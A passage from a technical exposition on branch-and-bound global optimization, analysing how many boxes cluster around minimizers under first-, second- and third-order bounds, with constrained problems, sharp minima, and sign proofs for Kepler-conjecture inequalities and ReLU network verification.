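All these counts require the minimizer to be at the centre of its box. For an off-centre minimizer, Wechsung and colleagues replace δ with twice the distance from the minimizer to the nearest face. If the minimizer is a quarter of the way across the box, this halves the effective width, and the limit for a single box drops from λ₁/8 to λ₁/32. If the minimizer is on a face, the effective width is zero. At least two boxes then contain it, so no bound can reduce the count to one.

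The worst case is a minimizer at a vertex. A box can lie on either side of the minimizer along each axis, so in n dimensions 2ⁿ boxes meet there, and the midpoint test cannot discard any of them. There are 4 such boxes in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and over a million in twenty.

Du and Kearfott's first theorem assumes that the minimizer is at a vertex. At least 2ⁿ boxes then remain, however small K is, whereas a centred minimizer leaves only one box once K is at most λ₁/8. Ordinary bisection can easily produce the vertex case. When it minimizes the sum of squares over [−1, 1]ⁿ, the first cut across each axis goes through the minimizer, which then stays on the border between boxes for the rest of the search. Wechsung and colleagues, like Kannan and Barton, assume that the program avoids this by re-centring a box on the minimizer.

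### How large K is in practice

To use these thresholds, one needs an estimate of K. Wechsung and colleagues provide one for αBB, a widely used second-order method. An αBB relaxation is a convex function that lies on or below the original function throughout the box. A convex function has no false valleys, so a local optimizer can find its minimum, which serves as the lower bound. On a box with sides [lᵢ, uᵢ], the relaxation is

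f(x) − Σ αᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ).

The subtracted term is zero at the corners of the box and positive inside. Along axis i it is a downward-opening parabola, so subtracting it adds 2αᵢ to the function's second derivative. The result is convex if every αᵢ is at least half the size of the most negative curvature in the box. A program can bound this curvature by evaluating the Hessian in interval arithmetic.

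The product (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals a quarter of the squared side length. So if α is the largest of the αᵢ and w is the width of the box, the relaxation is at most αnw²/4 below the function, and its minimum is at most that far below the function's minimum. The method is therefore second-order, with K ≤ αn/4.

One of Kannan and Barton's examples, x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ − x₁² − x₂² on the unit square, extends to n variables. With one variable, the second derivative is 12x² − 2. Its lowest value on [0, 1] is −2, so α = 1. The relaxation is x⁴ − x² − x(1 − x) = x⁴ − x, whose minimum is −0.47. The true minimum is −0.25, so the bound is 0.22 too low, just within the limit of 0.25.

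With n variables and α still equal to 1, K is at most n/4. The minimizer has every coordinate equal to 1/√2, and the curvature there is 4 in every direction, so the condition for a single box, K ≤ λ₁/8, is guaranteed only for n ≤ 2. For αBB in general, this condition becomes α ≤ λ₁/(2n), and staying below the last threshold, 9λ₁/4, requires α ≤ 9λ₁/n. Both limits on α shrink in proportion to 1/n.

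For this function, one can count the surviving boxes directly, assuming that they have a small width w and that the minimizer is at the centre of one of them. In the central box, the relaxation falls w²/4 below the minimum for each axis. In a box one step away along some axis, the relaxation is lowest on the near face, where that axis adds w²/2 to the function's height and the term subtracted for it is zero. A box one step away along s axes therefore has a lower bound of sw²/2 − (n − s)w²/4 relative to the minimum, and it survives if s ≤ n/3. However small w is, that leaves one box in two dimensions, 1,161 in ten and about 3.1 million in twenty. This growth is exponential because K increases with n while λ₁ stays the same.

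The cluster disappears if the program recomputes α for each box. α never increases as boxes get smaller. The function is convex on any box whose coordinates are all above 0.41, so α can be zero there. The relaxation is then the function itself, so its bound is exact.

Wechsung and colleagues warn that α does not always fall to zero. Near a smooth minimizer, one possible reason is a crude estimate of the curvature. For example, if a function of three variables has a Hessian with 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, its smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, so the function is convex and needs no correction. A common shortcut bounds the eigenvalues from below by subtracting the absolute values of the other entries in each row from the diagonal entry. Here it gives 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, so the program sets α = 0.45. The guaranteed K is then about 0.34, more than three times λ₁, and stays there however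 small the boxes become.

### Does a third-order bound do better?

With third-order bounds, the cluster disappears once ε is small enough, though a larger K requires a smaller ε. By the covering argument, one centred box is enough once ε ≤ λ₁³/(512K²). The difficulty is obtaining a third-order bound with a reasonable amount of computation.

Kumar and Bajaj start from the second-degree Taylor polynomial at the centre c of the box. If y is the offset from c, their cubic underestimator is

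f(c) + ∇f(c)ᵀy + ½yᵀH(c)y − (Θ/6)‖y‖³,

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. Let M be the greatest rate at which the Hessian changes within the box. The polynomial differs from the function by at most (M/6)‖y‖³, so subtracting the cubic term puts the whole expression on or below the function whenever Θ ≥ M. The largest possible offset is half the diagonal D of the box, which limits the error to (M + Θ)D³/48. If Θ stays bounded as the boxes shrink, the order is three. Since D can be as large as √n · w, the prefactor K can be as large as (M + Θ)n^(3/2)/48, so it too increases with the dimension.

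Kumar and Bajaj try to choose Θ large enough to make the underestimator concave along every axis, so that the program only has to evaluate it at the corners of the box. A box has 2ⁿ corners, which is over a million for n = 20, the highest dimension in their tests.

The paper illustrates the cubic method with x₁²x₂ on [−1, 1]². All second derivatives are zero at the centre, and interval arithmetic gives M ≤ 2√3. The underestimator is −‖y‖³/√3, which has a minimum of −1.63 at the corners, compared with the true minimum of −1. On the same box, αBB needs α = 1.62 and gives a bound of −3.24, so the cubic method is much tighter here.

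However, the corner rule fails near a smooth minimizer, as the example of x² in the previous section showed. Along an axis through the centre, the underestimator's second derivative at distance t is Θt less than the function's second derivative at c. At t = 0 the cubic term contributes nothing, so if the function curves upwards at c, as it does here, no value of Θ can make the underestimator concave there. The proof mistakenly replaces a quantity that has to be large with an upper bound on it.

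The formula for Θ also lowers the guaranteed order. Kumar and Bajaj set Θ to the larger of M and 0.6a/D, where a is the largest second derivative at the centre. Near a minimizer, 0.6a/D becomes the larger value as D shrinks. The error bound then includes the second-order term 0.0125aD².

In the x² example, the false lower bound stays above the true minimum no matter how narrow the box is. Once a local optimizer has found the minimizer, the program therefore discards the box that contains it. The reported answer may well be correct, but the search has not proved it, and the search can finish sooner than one with valid bounds.

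Kumar and Bajaj compared their method with αBB and an older second-order method on 130 problems. The older method subtracts a quadratic term to make the function concave along each axis, then checks the corners. All three used the same branching rule, local optimizer and tolerance (0.0001), and each run stopped after at most 1,999 boxes. The results give the share of problems solved within a limit, not average box counts.

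| Share of the 130 problems solved | Cubic | αBB | Older corner method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1,999 boxes | 87% | 81% | 73% |
| Within 1,000 seconds | 81% | 76% | 59% |
| Within 1,500 seconds | 83% | 78% | 64% |

The cubic method solved 82 per cent of the problems within 1,000 boxes, but αBB solved more when the limit on boxes was low. The cubic method also took less time per box, averaging at most 2.3 seconds on about 84 per cent of the problems, whereas αBB averaged at most about 3 seconds on 80 per cent. Part of this difference arises because αBB runs an optimizer to compute each bound, while the other two methods evaluate corners. Because the cubic method can wrongly discard boxes around a minimizer, its lead over αBB is weak evidence that third-order bounds reduce clustering.

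Close to a smooth minimizer, a valid third-order bound is possible without the corner rule. If the Hessian at the centre of the box has only positive eigenvalues, the Taylor polynomial is convex, and a standard solver can find its minimum over the box efficiently. Subtracting MD³/48 from this minimum gives a valid lower bound that is at most MD³/24 too low. The program still has to bound the third derivatives to obtain M, and a function of 20 variables has 1,540 different ones.

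## What changes when the minimizer lies at a kink or on a constraint?

First-order bounds can leave a growing cluster around a smooth interior minimizer because the function is flat there. At a kink or on the edge of the region, the slope need not be zero. For example, |x| rises at a rate of 1 on both sides of its minimum.

Suppose the function rises at a rate of at least L as one moves away from the minimizer. The midpoint test then discards box j, which begins at distance jw, whenever

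Ljw > Kw^β, or equivalently j > (K/L) · w^(β−1).

With first-order bounds, at most K/L + 1 boxes survive on each side, however narrow the boxes are, because the width cancels. Kearfott and Du derived this in 1993 for a minimizer at an endpoint of the search interval. They concluded that a severe cluster is possible there only if the order β is below 1, and that no cluster remains if β is above 1.

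### A minimizer at an endpoint

The test function was again (x − 1)², evaluated as x(x − 2) + 1. The minimizer is the left endpoint on both [1, 3] and [1.01, 5], but the slope there is zero on the first interval and 0.02 on the second.

| Limit on width | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes left from [1, 3] | 11 | 32 | 128 | 362 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Boxes left from [1.01, 5] | 10 | 24 | 45 | 50 | 51 | 51 |

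The second row can also be worked out by hand. If box j begins at distance a = 0.01 + jw from x = 1, interval arithmetic puts its lower bound at a² − (1 − a)w, while the true minimum is a². The best value comes from the midpoint of the last box that the program cut, which is w from the endpoint. Box j therefore survives when

0.02j + j(j + 1)w ≤ 1.01 + w.

This gives all six published counts. While w is large, the term j(j + 1)w dominates, and the count grows almost as it does from [1, 3]. Once w is far below 0.0004, the condition is effectively 0.02j ≤ 1.01, so j can be at most 50.

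The other test function, x² − sin x, behaves similarly. First-order bounds on [0.46, 5], which starts just to the right of the function's minimizer at 0.45018, left 6, 15, 19, 20, 20 and 20 boxes as the width decreased. On [0.45, 5], which contains the smooth minimizer, they left 4,671 at the smallest width. Second-order bounds on [0.46, 5] left four boxes at first and then two. The second of these two boxes starts at the midpoint that supplied the best value, so the test can't discard it even if the bounds are exact.

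The number of boxes that can survive may be large even when it is bounded. In n variables, the corresponding case is a minimizer at a corner of the search region. Let L be the least rise in the objective per unit of taxicab distance (the sum of the distances along the axes) from that corner. With first-order bounds, a box can survive only if its steps from the corner, added over all axes, total at most K/L. If J is K/L rounded down, the number of boxes that meet this condition is the binomial coefficient "n + J choose n", which equals one when K is below L. For J = 49, the value for (x − 1)² on [1.01, 5], the count is 50 in one dimension, 1,275 in two and 22,100 in three.

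### Kinks

The function 2|x| − x has its minimum, 0, at a kink. It rises at a rate of 1 on the right and 3 on the left. On the right, interval arithmetic gives the box [jw, (j + 1)w] a lower bound of 2jw − (j + 1)w = (j − 1)w, which is w too low because the variable appears twice. Boxes 0 and 1 therefore survive. On the left the bounds are exact, and only the box that touches the minimizer survives. In total, three boxes survive at every width, whereas bounds of the same order left thousands around x = 1 in the 1993 tests.

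Optimization theorists call such a point a sharp minimizer. *On the geometry of sharp minima* (2026) describes the function as lying above a cone whose tip is at the minimizer. Tilting the function slightly therefore doesn't move the minimizer, whereas any tilt moves the minimizer of a smooth function like x².

According to Kannan and Barton, section 2.3 of Wechsung's 2014 MIT thesis, *Global optimization in reduced space*, shows that first-order bounds may be enough in unconstrained problems when the objective isn't differentiable at the minimizer. Kannan and Barton extend the result to constrained problems, requiring only that the objective have a slope in each direction and that its rate of change be bounded near the minimizer.

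### What a bound has to do when there are constraints

Kannan and Barton minimize f(x) subject to inequalities g(x) ≤ 0 and equations h(x) = 0. A point is feasible if it satisfies all of them. To bound f on a box, a solver replaces f and the constraints with convex relaxations and minimizes the relaxed objective subject to the relaxed constraints. The result can be too low because the relaxed objective lies below f and because the relaxed constraints allow points that aren't feasible.

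The order of convergence therefore needs two conditions. For a box that contains a feasible point, the lower bound must be at most Kw^β below the lowest feasible objective value in the box. For a box around an infeasible point, the smallest violation in the relaxed problem must be at most Kᵥw^β below the true smallest violation in the box. The violation at a point is the distance from its constraint values to the nearest values the constraints allow. If the relaxed problem's smallest violation is positive, the relaxed problem has no solution and the solver can discard the box without using the objective.

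A companion paper, *Convergence-Order Analysis of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms for Constrained Problems* (Kannan and Barton, 2017), shows that convex relaxations give first-order bounds under mild assumptions. If the relaxations of the individual functions are second-order, the bound is also second-order at infeasible points and at points that satisfy the KKT conditions, the standard first-derivative conditions for a constrained minimum.

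### The five regions

With constraints, small boxes can pile up among infeasible points as well as feasible ones. To find out where, Kannan and Barton divide the search region into five parts, using a tolerance εᵥ on constraint violation and two tolerances on the objective, ε for feasible points and εₒ for infeasible ones. They choose the three tolerances so that the same box width δ is small enough for each test. With first-order bounds, δ = ε/K = εᵥ/Kᵥ = εₒ/Kₒ, where Kₒ is the prefactor for the objective alone.

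| Region | Constraints | Objective | What discards a box of width δ inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Violation above εᵥ | Any value | The relaxed constraints have no solution |
| X2 | Violation of at most εᵥ | More than εₒ above the minimum | The bound on the objective |
| X3 | Violation of at most εᵥ | At most εₒ above the minimum, or below it | Possibly neither test |
| X4 | Satisfied | More than ε above the minimum | The bound on the objective |
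| X5 | Satisfied | Within ε of the minimum | The bound on the objective, but perhaps only at this width |

Boxes in X1, X2 and X4 are easy to exclude because they are clearly infeasible or their objective values are clearly too high. X5 is the near-optimal region from the unconstrained case, where the solver may have to split boxes down to width δ. X3 can be worse because its points may have objective values below the constrained minimum, so the bound on the objective can't exclude them. They may also violate the constraints too slightly for the relaxed constraints to exclude them at width δ. The size of the cluster depends on how many boxes it takes to cover X3 and X5.

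### When one box is enough

For X5, only directions that lead to feasible points matter. Let L be the smallest slope of the objective in any such direction, per unit of taxicab distance. If L is positive, Kannan and Barton's linear-growth lemma says that, close enough to the minimizer x*, every feasible point satisfies

f(x) ≥ f(x*) + (L/2)‖x − x*‖₁,

where ‖x − x*‖₁ is the taxicab distance. Halving L leaves room for the objective to bend downwards. If the objective is convex, the full L is valid.

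Every point of X5 has a value within ε of the minimum, so its taxicab distance from x* is at most r = 2ε/L. A box centred on x* covers all such points if its width is at least 2r = 4ε/L. With first-order bounds, the width is δ = ε/K. The condition ε/K ≥ 4ε/L simplifies to

K ≤ L/4,

or K ≤ L/2 for a convex objective. The tolerance has cancelled, so a first-order method that meets this condition needs one box for X5 at any small ε. At a smooth interior minimum, one box was enough only with second-order bounds and K ≤ λ₁/8.

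As the prefactor K grows, the box counts follow the same sequence as in the smooth case, with 1 + 2n boxes for K up to L/2 and 1 + 2n² for K up to 3L/4. Wechsung gave a formula for larger K, up to 3L/2, and Kannan and Barton lowered that limit to 5L/4. The limit should probably be L, because above L the formula omits the same kind of boxes as the formula for smooth minimizers does.

Their second example has two variables. The task is to minimize −x₁ − x₂ subject to x₂ ≥ 3 and two upper limits on x₂:

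- x₂ ≤ 2x₁⁴ − 8x₁³ + 8x₁² + 2
- x₂ ≤ 4x₁⁴ − 32x₁³ + 88x₁² − 96x₁ + 36

The two upper curves cross at the minimizer, which is at about (2.33, 3.18). The first curve has slope 8.164 there, and the second has slope −4.700. The feasible points lie in a wedge below both curves.

To find L, we only need to check the two sides of the wedge. Moving down the first curve changes the variables in the ratio (−1, −8.164). Both decrease, so the objective rises by 1 per unit of taxicab distance. Moving down the second curve changes them in the ratio (1, −4.700). The objective rises by 4.7 − 1 = 3.7 over a taxicab distance of 5.7, so L = 3.7/5.7 ≈ 0.649.

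The objective is linear, hence convex, so one box covers X5 if K is at most 0.32. If K were 0.6, five boxes would be enough. Neither number of boxes changes as ε gets smaller.

X3 needs a similar condition in the infeasible directions. Kannan and Barton split these directions into a group where the objective must rise at a rate of at least Lₒ and a group where the violation must rise at a rate of at least Lᵥ. With first-order bounds, their inequalities imply that the box used for X5 also covers X3 if Kₒ ≤ Lₒ/4 and Kᵥ ≤ Lᵥ/4. In the example, they choose the groups so that Lₒ = 0.298 and Lᵥ = 1. The objective there is linear, so its relaxation is exact and only Kᵥ ≤ 1/4 matters for X3.

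### A first-order cluster outside the feasible set

Their fourth example shows how X3 can still cause a cluster. It minimizes x subject to x² ≤ 0 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so x = 0 is the only feasible point. They relax the constraint on a box that excludes 0 by replacing x² with its smallest value on the box minus the box's width w. This first-order bound is deliberately loose, since interval arithmetic would give the range of x² exactly.

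On the box [−(j + 1)w, −jw], the relaxed constraint is j²w² − w ≤ 0. It holds for every j from 1 up to 1/√w, even though these boxes violate the original constraint. Including the box that touches 0, 11 boxes remain at w = 0.01 and 101 at w = 0.0001. The objective on these boxes is below the constrained minimum of 0, so bounding the objective can remove only those within ε of 0.

The solver has to split a box at distance d from 0 until the pieces are narrower than d². Covering the distances from ε to 1 therefore takes at least about 1/ε boxes, or 1,000 for ε = 0.001. The linear objective doesn't prevent this, because the constraint violation, x², is flat at the minimizer. A second-order relaxation, with error Kw² on a box of width w, would leave only the boxes within √K box widths of 0.

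Rewriting the constraint as |x| ≤ 0 would also help. The solution is the same, but the violation rises at a rate of 1, so with the same error of w, only boxes 0 and 1 would survive on the left.

### Equations and curved boundaries

Linear growth usually fails when the only active constraints (those that hold with equality at the minimizer) are equations. If the feasible set is a smooth curve, one can move along it in both directions from the minimizer. An objective that rose at a constant rate in one direction would fall at that rate in the other, so its slope along the curve must be zero. Kannan and Barton prove that linear growth fails for differentiable functions at a minimizer that satisfies the KKT conditions and has other feasible points arbitrarily close to it. The linear-growth condition for X3 also fails.

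In one example, the objective is −12x₁ − 7x₂ + x₂² and the constraint is x₂ = 2 − 2x₁⁴. At the minimizer, about (0.72, 1.47), the objective's slope is about −12 along the first axis and −4 along the second. But substituting the constraint into the objective gives 4x₁⁸ + 6x₁⁴ − 12x₁ − 10, which has zero slope at the minimizer and a second derivative of about 68. First-order bounds can therefore produce a cluster along the curve.

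Equations reduce the dimension of the cluster in X5. If m independent equations determine m of the n variables, the first-order limit for a smooth minimum grows like ε^(−(n−m)/2) instead of ε^(−n/2). A solver can also eliminate those m variables and branch on the rest. Wechsung warns that the minimum of the reduced problem is very likely to be unconstrained, which brings the cluster problem back.

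In one exception, the constraint is x₁ = |x₂| and the objective is x₁ + 10x₂². The feasible curve has a kink at the minimizer (0, 0), and L = 1/2. In another, the constraint is x₂ = x₁³ and the objective is x₁ + x₂. The curve is smooth, but the additional constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 block one of the two directions along it, and L = 1.

Inequalities don't guarantee linear growth either. The minimizer of x₂ subject to x₂ ≥ x₁² is (0, 0), where the boundary of the feasible set is horizontal. X5 is the region between the parabola and the line x₂ = ε, which is 2√ε wide but only ε high. First-order boxes with K = 1 have width ε, so covering the region takes about 20 boxes at ε = 0.01 and 200 at ε = 0.0001. Kannan and Barton report that Goldsztejn and colleagues found experimentally that first-order methods can avoid clusters when the feasible set isn't tangent to a level set of the objective.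 For smooth functions, avoiding this tangency usually takes at least n active constraints, as at a corner of a box or where the two curves cross in the second example.

### Piecewise-linear functions

A piecewise-linear function, such as the margin function of a ReLU network, consists of finitely many linear pieces. If a minimizer is isolated, meaning that no other minimizer is nearby, it is always sharp. Close to it, the function rises at a constant rate in each direction. This rate is always positive and varies continuously with the direction, so it has a positive minimum, L. *Sharp, strong and unique minimizers for low complexity robust recovery* (2021) states the convex version of this result, that a minimizer of a convex piecewise-linear function is unique exactly when it is sharp. With first-order bounds, the number of boxes around an isolated minimizer therefore stays below a fixed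 limit, although that limit may be large if L is small compared with K.

The margin function from the two-unit network, 5 − |x₁ + x₂| on [−2, 2]², has isolated minimizers at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Moving into the square from either corner raises the function by 1 per unit of taxicab distance, so L = 1.

If the function were 5 − |x₁| instead, the minimum would be 3, attained at every point of the left and right edges of the square. The slope along those edges is zero, so L = 0. Each box that touches one of them contains a minimizer, so the midpoint test cannot discard it. The number of such boxes can still grow without limit, although they are not a cluster in the sense used so far. With first-order bounds and K = 1 along the edges, a search that stops at tolerance ε may need boxes of width ε there. Each edge is 4 units long, so it would need 400 boxes at ε = 0.01 and 40,000 at ε = 0.0001. With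 second-order bounds and K = 1, it would need 40 and 400.

For a k-dimensional face, the number of boxes grows like ε^(−k/β). A higher order slows this growth but can't stop it, whereas exact bounds would remove the need to cut along the face. Away from the face, the function still rises linearly. *Some dual conditions for global weak sharp minimality of nonconvex functions* (Uderzo, 2013) studies this property, called weak sharp minimality, which measures growth by the distance to the nearest minimizer instead of to a single point. First-order bounds can therefore keep the layer around a face a fixed number of boxes thick, even as the number along the face grows.

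## How many boxes does it take to prove that a function stays positive?

To prove that a function f is positive on a region, a search discards each box where its lower bound on f is above zero, and the proof is complete when no boxes are left. The computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges, relies on many proofs of this kind. The project involves about 1,000 nonlinear inequalities, according to *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* (Solovyev and Hales, 2013). Solovyev and Hales estimate that their formal procedure is about 3,000 times slower than an ordinary C++ program, so each box it avoids saves a lot of time.

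*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that Taylor bounds usually need fewer cuts than plain interval arithmetic. One of its examples, x − arctan x on [1, 2], can be checked by hand. Plain interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − arctan 2 ≈ −0.11, so the interval has to be cut once. A second-order Taylor bound from the midpoint gives about 0.11, which proves that the function is positive using one box.

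### The margin takes the place of the tolerance

The search is certain to settle a box of width w once Kw^β, the largest error its bound can have, is smaller than the function's minimum there. Since f is at least μ everywhere, this happens at the latest when the width falls below

δ = (μ/K)^(1/β).

This is the width that a minimization search needs for a tolerance of ε, with the margin μ in place of ε. A user chooses ε, but μ depends on the function and the region and is unknown when the search starts.

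In minimization, the boxes that touch the minimizer remain for as long as the search continues, but in a sign proof the search discards every box once its width is below δ. The work in a sign proof is therefore the total number of boxes the search creates before then.

Cutting the whole region into boxes of width δ would take about (K/μ)^(n/β) boxes per unit of volume. With K = 1, first-order bounds (β = 1) and a margin of μ = 0.001, a square of side 1 would need about a million boxes. A search that cuts only undecided boxes (those whose lower bound is not above zero) can use far fewer, because wider boxes are enough wherever the function is well above zero.

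### Adding up the boxes

Around a point x, the search can settle a box of width about (f(x)/K)^(1/β), provided that f doesn't vary much across the box. The volume of such a box is (f(x)/K)^(n/β), so the number of boxes per unit of volume is the reciprocal of this. Adding up over the region gives

N ≈ ∫ (K/f(x))^(n/β) dx.

This is a calculation based on the box counts for minimization, not a published theorem about network verifiers. It resembles a rigorous result that *The Complexity of Subdivision for Diameter-Distance Tests* (Burr, Gao and Tsigaridas, 2018) uses for algorithms that keep cutting a region until every piece passes a test. Let F(x) be the volume of the smallest undecided box that can contain x. Every final box came from cutting an undecided one, so if each cut halves a box, the final box has a volume of at least F(x)/2 for every x in it. The integral of 2/F(x) over that box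 is then at least 1, so the integral over the whole region is at least the number of final boxes. If the search never ends, the integral is infinite. *Applications of Continuous Amortization to Bisection-based Root Isolation* (Burr, 2013) assigns each point x the amount 1/F(x) to account for the work that the algorithm may have to do nearby.

The simple estimate replaces F(x) with (f(x)/K)^(n/β). For first-order bounds, using K + G instead of K makes this a valid F, where G is a bound on how much f changes per unit of distance, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If a box of width w is undecided, the minimum of f over it is at most Kw, so f is at most (K + G)w everywhere in it.

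### A quadratic with a small margin

The 1993 test function becomes a sign problem if we raise it by μ. Take f(x) = μ + (x − 1)² on [0, 2], evaluated as x(x − 2) + 1 + μ, and number the boxes outwards from x = 1 as before. Interval arithmetic gives box j a lower bound of j(j + 1)w² − w + μ, so the box is undecided when

j(j + 1) ≤ (w − μ)/w².

While w is much larger than μ, the right-hand side is close to 1/w, and the cluster grows like 2/√w, as in minimization. The right-hand side peaks at 1/(4μ) when w = 2μ. At that width, 100 boxes are undecided if μ = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 if μ = 10⁻⁶. As w decreases further, the cluster shrinks quickly, and it disappears once w is below μ.

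A search that starts from [0, 2] and halves every undecided box comes close to this peak. For μ = 10⁻⁴, it has 32 undecided boxes at a width of 1/256, 60 at 1/1,024, 98 at 1/4,096, 76 at 1/8,192 and none at 1/16,384. The minimization search still had 256 boxes at that last width.

Each cut replaces one box with two, so the number of final boxes is one more than the number of cuts. The table gives the totals for three margins.

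| Margin μ | Most boxes undecided at any one width | Value of the integral, first order | Final boxes, first order | Final boxes, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10 | 29 | 44 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 312 | 464 | 16 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 3,140 | 4,270 | 22 |

With K = 1, the integral is very nearly π/√μ. The search uses 1.4 to 1.5 times that many boxes because it can only halve a box, and so usually makes it narrower than necessary.

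The last column is for the mean-value form, which gives box j a lower bound of (j² − ¾)w² + μ. At each width, only the two boxes that touch x = 1 can be undecided, and the search settles them once ¾w² is below μ. Making the margin 100 times smaller adds six boxes, whereas with first-order bounds it multiplies the total by about ten. Writing the function as μ + (x − 1)² gives exact bounds, so a single box proves the result for any positive margin.

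### How the count grows as the margin shrinks

In several variables, the number of boxes depends on how fast the function rises away from its minimum. Near a smooth minimizer with curvature λ in every direction, f is about μ + ½λr² at distance r. The region where f is below 2μ is the same as the near-optimal region in minimization, with μ in place of ε. Covering it takes about μ^(−n/2) boxes with first-order bounds and a number independent of μ with second-order bounds.

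With second-order bounds, the boxes further out also add to the count. We can divide the region around the minimizer into shells, each reaching twice as far out as the one inside it. From one shell to the next, f becomes four times as large, so the boxes can be twice as wide. The volumes of the shell and of each box both grow by a factor of 2ⁿ, so every shell needs the same number of boxes. The total number of boxes therefore grows like the number of shells, which is log(1/μ).

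For third-order bounds, the integral stays bounded as μ shrinks, but it underestimates the number of boxes. It is based on boxes of width proportional to r^(2/3), which is more than r when r is small. A box that wide at distance r may contain the minimizer, where the function is only μ. At μ = 0, for example, the integral is finite, but the search can never settle the box that contains the minimizer. When μ is positive, the search has to keep halving that box until its width is about δ, and each cut leaves another box to settle. If the bounds are as loose as K allows, the total therefore grows at least like log(1/μ), although the number of undecided boxes at each width stays bounded.

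| Shape of f near its minimum | Order of the bounds | The integral | Final boxes when the search halves boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | μ^(−n/2) | μ^(−n/2) |
| Quadratic | 2 | log(1/μ) | log(1/μ) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Bounded | log(1/μ) |
| Sharp | 1 | log(1/μ) | log(1/μ) |
| Sharp | 2 or 3 | Bounded | log(1/μ) |
| Linear growth away from a k-dimensional face, k ≥ 1 | 1 | μ^(−k) | μ^(−k) |

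*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) makes a similar comparison for minimization. The amount of computation is polynomial in 1/ε for first-order methods and proportional to log(1/ε) for second-order methods, though the constant can be very large if the problem is badly conditioned (much flatter in some directions than in others). For third-order methods, the amount of computation eventually stops depending on the conditioning. Likewise, in a sign proof, the number of boxes in each shell is proportional to (K/λ)^(n/2) at second order, while at third order the boxes close to the minimizer are small enough that K/λ doesn't matter.

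At a sharp minimum, f is about μ + Lr, so doubling the distance roughly doubles the function once Lr is well above μ. First-order boxes can then be twice as wide in each successive shell, so each shell needs about the same number of boxes and the total again grows like log(1/μ). The constant can still be large. If f = μ + L·max|xᵢ| and K = L, the integral grows by about n·2ⁿ·ln 100 each time the margin becomes 100 times smaller, which is 37 boxes in two dimensions and about 47,000 in ten. The smaller margin adds these boxes to the total, whereas at a quadratic minimum it multiplies the first-order count, as it does in minimization.

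When the minimum lies along a k-dimensional face, the number of boxes next to the face grows like μ^(−k/β), as in minimization. Boxes farther out are wider and fewer, so those next to the face dominate the count. The integral can also be too low here if β is above 1, because it is again based on boxes that would reach the face.

The margin function of a ReLU network rises linearly from any isolated minimizer, so a small margin adds relatively few boxes if the bounds are first-order and K is not much larger than the slope L. If the margin function is constant along a face, the number of boxes can grow like a power of 1/μ. If it is nearly constant there, the number can grow the same way over a limited range of margins.

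### A margin of exactly zero

If the minimum is exactly zero, the box that contains the minimizer has a lower bound of zero or less at every width. The test is always inconclusive on that box, so the search may go on forever even though f is never negative.

*Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) shows that this kind of failure affects only statements that a tiny change could make false. A statement is called robust if its truth value survives all sufficiently small changes to the functions in it. For example, the statement that sin x = 0 has a solution in [−1, 1] is true and robust. The statement that sin x = 1 has a solution in [1, 2] is true but not robust, since raising the right-hand side slightly leaves no solution. The paper gives a procedure for a large class of statements about real numbers that always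 ends with the correct answer if the statement is robust. If the statement is not robust, the procedure may run forever, but it never gives a wrong answer.

The statement that f ≥ 0 throughout a region belongs to this class. If its margin μ is positive, the statement is robust because it remains true when f changes by less than μ at every point. If the margin is zero, lowering f by any amount makes the statement false.

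### Regions that contain the boundary

If f is positive in some parts of the region and negative in others, the search can still look for where it is positive. It then also discards boxes whose upper bound is below zero, and the undecided boxes form a layer along the decision boundary.

No bounding method can settle a box that the boundary passes through, because the function takes both signs in it. *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) proves that, for any continuous function on the unit cube that takes both positive and negative values, the boundary contains at least κ·w^(−(n−1)) points that are all more than w apart, where κ > 0 depends on the function but not on w. A box of width w can contain at most one of these points, so covering the boundary takes at least that many boxes, whereas a set of minimizers is often just a few points.

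Suppose we widen the inputs of the two-unit network to [−3, 3]², so that the lines x₁ + x₂ = 5 and x₁ + x₂ = −5 cut across two corners of the square. Each line runs diagonally through at least 100 boxes of width 0.01, so together they cross at least 200. At a width of 0.0001, they cross at least 20,000. In ten dimensions, if κ = 1, a width of 0.1 requires a billion boxes.

Higher-order bounds make the undecided layer thinner, but they can't reduce the number of boxes that the boundary crosses. They do help in finding a set that contains the boundary and on which |f| is at most ε. First-order bounds need boxes of width proportional to ε, while second-order bounds allow wider boxes, proportional to √ε. For well-behaved functions, the number of function evaluations in Bachoc and colleagues' second-order method grows like ε^(−(n−1)/2). They prove that no deterministic method based only on function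 values can guarantee slower growth for all convex functions whose gradient changes at a bounded rate.

### Slight violations

The search that Bunel and colleagues describe stops at the first input it finds where the margin function is negative, so a verifier doesn't have to map the boundary. This makes a slight violation much easier to handle than an equally small positive margin.

The function f(x) = (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁴ is negative between 0.99 and 1.01. Any box that contains x = 1 and is narrower than 0.02 has its midpoint in this interval, so a search that evaluates midpoints finds a counterexample by the time its boxes are that narrow. At that width, a first-order cluster has only about 14 boxes. To prove that (x − 1)² + 10⁻⁴ is positive, a first-order search has to continue until its boxes are narrower than 0.0001.

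If a function of n variables has a quadratic minimum with value −ν, the inputs that violate the property fill a region whose width is proportional to √ν. When the boxes in a first-order search have shrunk to roughly that width, about ν^(−n/4) of them are undecided, compared with the μ^(−n/2) boxes that a proof requires. A local optimizer may find a counterexample before the search makes any cuts.

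### When a Lipschitz constant is all that is known

The integral above estimates how many boxes a search with given bounds will use. A better method might need fewer, but for methods that use only a Lipschitz constant, a similar integral also gives a lower bound on the work required.

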